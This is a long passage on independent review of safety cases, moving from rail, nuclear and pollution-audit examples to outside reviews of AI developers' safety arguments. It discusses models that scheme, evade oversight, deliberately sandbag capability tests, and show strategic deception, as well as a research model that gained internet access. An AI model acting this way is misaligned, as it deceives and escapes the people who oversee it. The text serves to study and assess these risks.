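A human reviewer who works only from documents the author chose will miss the misfiled driver's report too, even if the reviewer is honest and has no stake in the train. Independent challenge means having a safety case examined by people who neither wrote it nor gain from its acceptance. This definition covers the reviewer's motives, but a reviewer also needs the means to find faults and a way to get people to act on them.

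Suppose the train manufacturer hires an outside firm to review the safety case for its doors. The manufacturer chose and pays the firm, which has a reason to be agreeable if it wants the next contract. If the firm may see only the finished case, it can criticise the argument but cannot search the complaints file. If it has promised confidentiality, the manufacturer can shelve an unwelcome report, and other companies with similar doors learn nothing. If the official who approves the doors doesn't have to answer the report, even correct criticism may change nothing. And if the firm sends someone who knows nothing about brakes, or gives a good engineer only an afternoon, fixing the other problems will not help much.

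A reviewer can have some of these advantages without the rest. The Nimrod's independent adviser worked for a different company from the safety case's main author, but signed off without reading the reports. The brake engineer might work for the manufacturer and so fail a formal test of independence, but knows enough to disagree and is evidently inclined to.

### A regulator and a safety assessor

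The British nuclear regulator, ONR, recovers nearly all its costs from the industry it regulates. This matters less than it would for a hired reviewer, because a company that dislikes ONR's conclusions cannot switch to another regulator or withhold the fee.

ONR's review of the EPR, a French reactor design, shows what a regulator in this position can do. In November 2009, ONR's predecessor and the Finnish and French regulators issued a joint public statement objecting that the systems for running the reactor day to day were too closely interconnected with the systems meant to protect it when something went wrong. The British review was still under way, and the designers could not get approval without resolving the objection. Their changes for Britain included a backup safety system that did not use computers.

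An independent safety assessor usually has less power. The 2003 edition of the railway signalling standard EN 50129 even lets the assessor work for the supplier if the safety authority agrees. The assessor must then be independent of the project team and report directly to the authority. This arrangement trades some financial independence for better knowledge of the product.

Assessors from outside the company can also miss a great deal, as BlackBerry QNX's certification auditors did for years. There is no sign that the auditors were lenient, but they probably had less opportunity than a colleague to ask programmers about steps they had skipped.

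### Reviewing an argument in stages

In 2007 Tim Kelly proposed that reviewers work through a safety argument in four stages. They first make sure they understand it by identifying the claims, the evidence and the links between them. They then check that it is well formed, with no circular reasoning or unsupported claims. Next they ask whether the author has written down enough for anyone to judge the argument. They criticise it and try to defeat it only in the last stage.

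Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) explain in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* that reviewers look for rebutting and undercutting defeaters in this last stage. They credit Kelly as the first to apply defeaters derived from Toulmin's model of argument to assurance cases.

The original door case would easily pass the first two stages. At the third, a reviewer might ask why three sub-claims are enough to support the top-level claim, and the author would have to state that the list of hazards is complete. Someone trained in logic could do all of this. The fourth stage requires knowledge of trains, so a review team that spends most of its time on the first three may produce a tidy report without finding the sliding wheels.

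Jarzębowicz and Wardziński also reviewed a draft assurance case for an infusion pump, written by researchers at Kansas State University. It had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. The reviewer recorded only doubts that seemed credible and found 127. The reviewer first used a list of five types of defeater as a checklist, but soon found it more efficient to search freely, because the types were too general and doubts were often hard to classify. This is one reviewer's impression, with no count of what each approach found. The draft was also deliberately incomplete, so the total is weak evidence about finished cases.

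Current British guidance stresses the timing of review. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that a developing case often contains "aspirational" claims, which the author expects to support later. It considers critical review essential to stop these claims from becoming self-fulfilling, and wants evidence gathered broadly enough to reveal counter-evidence. It also wants people to use the case in early decisions, such as whether to accept the basic safety concept. A reviewer who saw the door case at that point could have asked for tests on greased rails before the test team booked the dry track.

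### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest evidence about who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit.

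Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

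The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Another team re-measured a random 20% |
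| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. To check the usual audits, the researchers also had the other team re-measure pollution at some of the plants that kept the old system. The auditors at those plants had reported 93 per cent of airborne particle readings within the legal limit, but the other team found only 41 per cent within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

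Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so the reform did not simply attract more honest or more competent auditors.

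The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Accurate audits therefore seem to have mattered most where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

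The experiment tested the reforms only as a package. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. But the researchers did not assign the pay separately, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired. A regulator that copied only the central payment could not count on a similar improvement.

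### Whether anyone can check a judgement

The Gujarat researchers could send a second team to the same chimney and compare the two numbers. No equivalent check exists for the judgement that a list of hazards is complete. Greenwell's two readers agreed on only 8 of 45 fallacies, but that doesn't suggest either of them was corrupt. Paying reviewers according to how well they agree with a second reviewer could also do harm, because it would reward them for reporting obvious faults and leaving out the unusual ones that only they had noticed, which may be the most valuable findings.

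Parts of a safety case do allow something like re-measurement. An outside team could repeat a random sample of the tests, compare the cited results with the raw records, or count the hazards that are still open. If each result has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an author who has falsified ten results has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with 20 per cent for an author who has falsified only one. Spot checks would not reveal that a test had been left out, and they are better at catching routine falsification, as in Gujarat, than a single false entry in an otherwise honest case.

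Duflo and colleagues mention another possibility, from theoretical work by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could put a few known flaws into a copy of a safety case before sending it for review. This would quickly expose a reviewer who had not read the case. It would reveal less about whether a diligent reviewer could find a flaw nobody had thought of, since someone has to think of the planted ones.

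Random assignment and central payment transfer more easily because they do not depend on knowing the right answer, but they require enough reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas a new type of reactor might have only a handful of qualified reviewers, some of whom have worked for the developer or hope to. Choosing one of them at random does not remove those ties, but it does prevent the developer from replacing a reviewer who is being difficult.

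### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan so that they don't agree to it too readily. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this practice with real disagreement. Charlan Nemeth describes the experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. In each group with dissent, one member secretly worked for the experimenters and typed the same scripted objections.

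The groups differed in what people believed about the dissenter. In some, she seemed to be giving her own opinion. In others, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Even the devil's advocate known to believe her own argument had no significant effect.

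An earlier experiment by Nemeth suggests a reason. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case and then wrote down their thoughts. Those who had heard a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a part differently, partly because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

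There seems to be no direct replication, but related experiments support a weaker version of the finding. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preferred option. In a review of their own research on groups, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but less than real disagreement did.

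Other studies are more favourable to devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk (*Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose a better recommendation than groups that relied on expert advice. Waddell (*Uncovering hidden profiles*) found that teams using the technique selected the best solution but had more personal conflict, which might make the solution harder to carry out. Devil's advocacy may also work together with real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, 2009) found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

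These experiments suggest that appointed critics are a poor substitute for people who actually disagree, but they don't show that appointed critics are useless. None of them counted the faults that people found in a technical argument, and for some faults the critic's sincerity should hardly matter. If a devil's advocate points out that a locked wheel makes the speed sensor read zero, the company can test this and will get the same result whatever the devil's advocate believes. Sincerity probably matters more for doubts that nobody can test, such as whether two engineers and an old document are a good enough basis for a hazard list, because a manager can easily dismiss such an objection as part of the exercise.

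A company could therefore look for engineers who already have doubts before assigning someone to invent them. This works only if those engineers can speak without damaging their careers. If they can't, an official role as critic might protect them somewhat, although Nemeth's results suggest their colleagues would then take them less seriously.

### What review costs

Review takes time and documentation, and *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, argues that it has gone badly wrong in the nuclear industry. According to the report, Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and regulation is central to the country's decline in the field. A single defence project can face as many as six regulators, with none in the lead. Regulators often make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the risk,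 and people excuse poor outcomes by pointing to how well they followed the process.

Fingleton wants safety cases to become documents for the operator's own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Lord Cullen and Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint. Heavy review could contribute to the problem, because each question from a reviewer adds a few pages and nobody is rewarded for taking any out. The added length can also make a weak argument harder to challenge, because the next reviewer has more to read before reaching it.

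A reviewer who is independent of the developer can still be biased against approval. Fingleton observes that the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. An official who approves a dangerous reactor may face an inquiry, while one who delays a safe reactor by two years probably will not. Fingleton also finds that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial incentive to contest disproportionate decisions.

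Reviewers may also know too little. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which Fingleton led, reports that qualified staff are scarce, the workforce is ageing, and ONR faces a "cliff-edge" loss of capability as people retire. A reviewer who does not understand a design well enough to say what is wrong with it can always ask for another analysis. Most people who do understand it learnt by working in the industry, so a regulator that refused to hire anyone with past ties to developers would probably get worse reviews.

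The UK government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but they are not an argument for letting developers choose their own reviewers. Fingleton credits the British nuclear industry with an excellent safety record under expert and independent regulators, and reports that most of the organisations consulted stressed how much people trust them. The main complaints are about duplicated and disproportionate regulation. Fingleton would merge the defence nuclear regulator into ONR and create a commission to make the final decision on major questions, after hearing regulators, companies and others in public where security allows. The commission could strengthen independent challenge, since it would have to deal with a reviewer's objection openly, or weaken it if a government in a hurry expected the commission to overrule objections.

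Evidence about costs is also easier to collect than evidence about benefits. A company can say what a year's delay cost, but nobody can identify the accident that a reviewer's question prevented. The taskforce was asked to find faster and cheaper ways of building without compromising safety, so it heard a lot about delay. It does not cite individual responses, partly so that people would speak openly, so outsiders cannot easily judge how typical the complaints are. The complaints do suggest that adding reviewers is an expensive way to make up for reviewers who lack knowledge or access. The door case needed someone who understood brakes and could read the drivers' reports, and a second or third general review of the same documents would probably have missed the sliding wheels again.

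## An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In early 2026, six people independent of Google DeepMind reviewed one of the company's safety cases. They knew a good deal about safety engineering and AI but had almost no access to the system or its developers. Their review is one of the few published outside critiques of a safety case for a frontier AI model.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe the problems they found in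 the argument and recommend how others should conduct such reviews.

### The two branches of the argument

It is very hard to show that a model has no bad aims, so Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had some. In one branch of the argument, they claim that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as good at getting round oversight (stealth) as the most skilled humans, and have a basic ability to work out and use facts about its own situation (situational awareness). In the other branch, they claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

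Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has enough stealth, and A that it has enough situational awareness. The argument is then:

1. If H, then S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore not H.

This argument is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises, and the first one matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has enough stealth despite its test results, and an independent 20 per cent chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that the model could cause severe harm is then 2 per cent if harm requires both abilities, but 28 per cent if either is enough. The abilities are probably not independent, since a model that is good at one may well be good at the other. In that case the chance could be as high as 10 per cent even if harm requires both.

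Barrett and colleagues think one ability might be enough in some settings. For example, a model has less need to work out its situation if its users have already described it. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven tests of situational awareness. On eight of the awareness tests, it never succeeded in 50 attempts. It did better at stealth, where its results on two tests were similar to people's.

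### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, helped develop. Unlike METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic, they had little contact with the company whose work they were reviewing. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

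The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Two of them then each took a branch of the argument, checked every step and criticised the other's findings. The team also modelled the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases.

In their first reading, the reviewers had already found many of the problems they later described in detail, at least when they pooled everyone's notes. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. The two readers in Greenwell and colleagues' study also found mostly different faults, so it may be better to have several people read a case briefly than one person read it at length. Barrett and colleagues add that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information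 before spending more time on it. Much of the four person-months seems to have gone into explaining and supporting doubts the team already had.

Their list has about twenty defeaters. Phuong and colleagues had already raised about half of them.

### What the top-level claim leaves open

The top-level claim is that model X, used in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell exactly what the claim covered.

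Phuong and colleagues give examples of severe harm but no threshold. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind researchers have described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and have left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they drew one from a New York law on AI and a British government scale for security risks. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

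Model X could mean the language model alone, or the model together with the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system, with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results. They concluded that Google DeepMind had tested only one component, the language model. That conclusion is a little unfair, because the model card describes at least one test in which the model acted as an agent in a computing environment. But the test set-up was not the system that employees would use, and the safety case does not establish that the results apply to that system.

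Deployment Y was "internal", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android, so a failure in a Google-wide deployment could do far more damage.

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for about four months and to cover the model's immediate successors. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody could measure when this limit had passed. They also point out that situational awareness, planning and some of the other skills that stealth requires make a model more useful. The company was therefore working to increase the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

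The claim is also broader than the argument for it, which is mostly about scheming. The claim covers every way a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The reviewers took this breadth to be deliberate, because Phuong and colleagues assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim therefore depends on that assumption.

### Two accidents as counterexamples

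Phuong and colleagues compare AI models with employees. They claim that humans under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infer that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Their diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

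The reviewers offer two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update relied on a program that should have received 21 inputs but received only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never read it. The new update required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input and crashed the computer.

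An automatic checker had approved the update because it, too, assumed there were 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers. Its earlier tests, like the 600 attempts to open the train door on a dry track, did not include the condition that mattered.

The other counterexample is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), the firm broke a function in its trading software in 2005 and left it in place, although nobody was meant to use it. In July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, which set off the old function when the market opened on 1 August. In 45 minutes the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

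Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that the firm had largely used its reviews to list its existing controls and check that they worked as intended, when it should have looked at what might malfunction. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod safety case for much the same reason.

If the premise means that nobody under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, one counterexample refutes it. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't count. Google DeepMind could still deny that the CrowdStrike outage was severe, since "significantly harm humanity" suggests something worse than several days of disruption.

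A bigger problem is that both were accidents, whereas Phuong and colleagues were mainly thinking of sabotage. Oversight might prevent most sabotage even if it misses honest mistakes, because most employees do not want to cause harm and those who do must fear an investigation. But CrowdStrike's automatic checker examined only the update, so it would have approved the same update from someone who meant harm. The accidents are good evidence that a very harmful change can get through ordinary checks without stealth, but much weaker evidence about how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose.

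They count more directly against the broad top-level claim, which covers blunders by a misaligned model as well as scheming. Barrett and colleagues suggest either narrowing this claim or adding arguments about the other ways a model could cause harm.

The reviewers mention only in passing what may be a better counterexample. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders took unauthorised positions and hid them. The trader acted deliberately, and the loss was well above $1 billion. But hiding the positions took stealth, and it is hard to say whether that stealth was "top human-level" because the safety case does not define the term precisely.

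The comparison with employees also assumes that companies will oversee AI models at least as closely as people, and that models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. Phuong and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. Models can work faster than people, may have more opportunities to cause harm, and may be superhuman at some tasks. Companies also have an economic incentive to oversee them less. In one Google DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

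Barrett and colleagues call the premise "an intuitive analogy", which seems right. Their two main counterexamples do not show that it is false in the sense Phuong and colleagues probably intended. But the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, and Google DeepMind offered very little evidence for such an important premise.

### What the tests support

The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They graded the answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much.

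| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

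The safety case depends on the claims that the model lacks these abilities, but the tests support those claims only weakly. A model might fail an awareness test because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly, and better software in a deployed system might make up for those weaknesses. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they could not measure awareness that a model might build up over weeks of use.

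A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this it would have to recognise that it was being tested, which takes some situational awareness. A failed awareness test therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks awareness, because the model could be hiding it.

The eleven awareness tests also overlapped so much that the reviewers counted only about three distinct ones. Nine measured essentially the same thing. If each independent failure multiplied the odds that the model lacks awareness by 1.5 (an invented figure), eleven failures would multiply them by about 86, but three by only 3.4. Of the five stealth tests, two provided most of the support for the claim, and another two counted slightly against it.

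Phuong and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the comparisons to humans "with a pinch of salt".

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence thought the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the output directly useful. The team recommends this step, a central part of Assurance 2.0, only if time permits. The most valuable result was probably the distinction between failing a test and lacking an ability, which a careful reader could make without any theory of confirmation.

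### The three counter-cases

The reviewers developed their main objections into counter-cases, arguing that Google DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm. They did not argue in any of the counter-cases that the model would cause such harm.

The reviewers' counter-case about testing adds a more general doubt to those about sandbagging and overlap. Safety engineers typically want a system that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and testing from the outside cannot demonstrate this. If a model fails a test in all of fifty attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 6 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion failed attempts.

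In their counter-case about oversight, the reviewers first point out that Google DeepMind does not describe who would check the model's work, what they could approve, or how quickly they could stop the model. They add that people get tired, trust automated output too readily, and cannot read everything a fast model produces. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of what it is supposed to oversee.

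The last counter-case is about the organisation. Even excellent test results would not show that the company deploys the version it tested, that its testing software is reliable, or that its managers would resist commercial pressure to weaken controls. The Nimrod inquiry found that a finished safety case may reveal nothing about such failings.

The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left the diagrams out of the paper to save space. Readers therefore cannot check those arguments step by step, the way the reviewers checked Google DeepMind's.

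### Research paper or basis for a decision

Barrett and colleagues also praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own defeaters. They think the tests are thoughtful and commend Google DeepMind for releasing them publicly. They attribute the case's shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to this company in particular.

This openness counted against Google DeepMind in the review. Phuong and colleagues called their defeaters important but said the case would still hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, unresolved defeaters leave a claim unsupported. If Phuong and colleagues had left the defeaters out, the reviewers would have had to find them all themselves, and a less careful reader might have thought the case stronger. The reviewers worry that published criticism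 could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. If the case was only exploratory research, that standard is too harsh. The company's documents support both readings. The model card uses the test results to report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the level of ability that would call for extra safeguards. But that September, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks, described the levels for this kind of risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

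Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) applies the argument to the company's next major model. It again calls the approach exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Whatever the original paper was for, the company was now relying on that paper's main premise to explain why a worrying result about a released model was acceptable. The reviewers' demand for better evidence seems fair for that use.

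The same report, which the reviewers do not cite, contains some evidence in the company's favour. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, so there was no sudden jump between the two models on these tests. Google DeepMind also looked for sandbagging, automatically and by reading transcripts. It found that the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but found no examples of deliberate failure. These checks cannot rule out sandbagging, but they partly address one of the reviewers' complaints, at least for the later model.

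Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. The next version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company dates to 17 April 2026, has a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness, separate from its critical levels. That is six days before the review's date, so the change was not a response to the published review, although the company may already have seen a draft.

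### How much weight the review can bear

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This is a sensible way to counter an author's confirmation bias, but people who look for faults usually find some, and the team reviewed only one safety case. Without a stronger case for comparison, it is hard to judge from their long list of faults how weak this one is. They also chose a standard that the case was almost certain to fail, because no argument that relies on testing a model from the outside could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

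Nobody knows whether the faults mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been incapable of severe harm, in which case the conclusion was true even though the argument failed to establish it. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had never done some analyses or had done them without publishing them. They found no hazard log, for example, but acknowledged that one might exist inside the company.

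The reviewers' most reliable findings are the ones that depend least on their attitude. Anyone can check whether the paper defines severe harm, whether it contains the promised examples, and whether nine of the eleven tests are much alike. The reviewers' judgement that the evidence gives "weak" rather than "moderate" support is harder to check, and another team might have graded it differently.

Barrett and Bloomfield later tried to build on the case with different colleagues. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company would need to know what the AI developer had shown about the model before it could argue that its own use was safe. They withdrew the oversight premise they had inherited from the original case, and concluded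 that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not currently supply. The company is fictional and two of the original reviewers led the work, so this is not an independent test of their criticisms. But it gives a practical reason to specify the system and its setting, since a customer cannot otherwise tell whether the developer's argument applies to its own robots.

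## How AI developers argue for safety, and who checks them

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked from published documents and had almost no contact with the company. Some outsiders now see far more. METR has read confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and in late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside assessors. OpenAI has also named the executives who can reject a safety case. In nearly all of these arrangements, the developer still chooses its reviewers and has some control over what they publish.

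### What OpenAI asks for before training

Most safety cases support a decision to use a finished system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation earlier, before anyone continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

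The company had a recent reason to ask early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, on 18 November, reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI published the guidelines during that time.

Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. In September, OpenAI was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

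The guidelines say a good deal about who should challenge the argument. The details here come from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The case has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. It then goes through these steps:

1. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
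2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.
3. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The rule about pausing is similar to how Assurance 2.0 treats defeaters, where an unresolved doubt leaves the claims above it unsupported. The dissent report resembles a small counter-case. Its value will depend on who writes it, since Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues may discount a critic who is only playing a role.

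The individual veto is a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the policy in August 2026.

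Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three executives would object to 30 per cent of bad safety cases. If they judge independently, at least one objects to about 66 per cent of bad cases, whereas a majority objects to only about 22 per cent. But the three executives read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will tend to miss the same faults, and the benefit of giving each of them a veto will be smaller.

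The senior leader in charge of a training run is also held accountable in performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it might also make them slower to admit that a case they approved was wrong.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify their contents. The public is to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company had called this aspirational seven weeks earlier, so the progress was quick, but the name matters less than how close these documents come to a full safety case.

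### When Google DeepMind requires a safety case

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, requires a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches a critical level of ability. A governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate. This version extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

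A lot depends on the judgement that a model has not reached a critical level, because it determines whether anyone has to write a safety case at all. Google DeepMind's argument about stealth and situational awareness shows how open to dispute such a judgement can be. A company with strict standards for safety cases could still require one too late if its tests underestimate what the model can do.

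### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues for safety in periodic risk reports that cover its models together instead of supporting a single release. The first was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two named employees and an outside review by METR.

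For that outside review, METR (2025) read the drafts with and without redactions, then asked for more evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. METR agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had brought out previously unclear information and sped up some changes in Anthropic's practices, which an outsider reading only the finished report could not have done.

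The 186-page August 2026 report covers the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and AI help with chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

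An author who cared only about persuading readers would probably have left both of these out, so they count in Anthropic's favour. The filters also show the limits of reviewing an argument. For eleven months, a claim that Anthropic's models ran with these filters would have had a large exception that could be found only by checking whether the filters were on, not by scrutinising the argument's logic. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports deal with sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so its reviewers were not checking the filters.

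Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months, but commits the company only to working towards making comprehensive public outside reviews its normal practice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, can request an external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. METR later reviewed two sections of the report anyway.

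### What METR disputed

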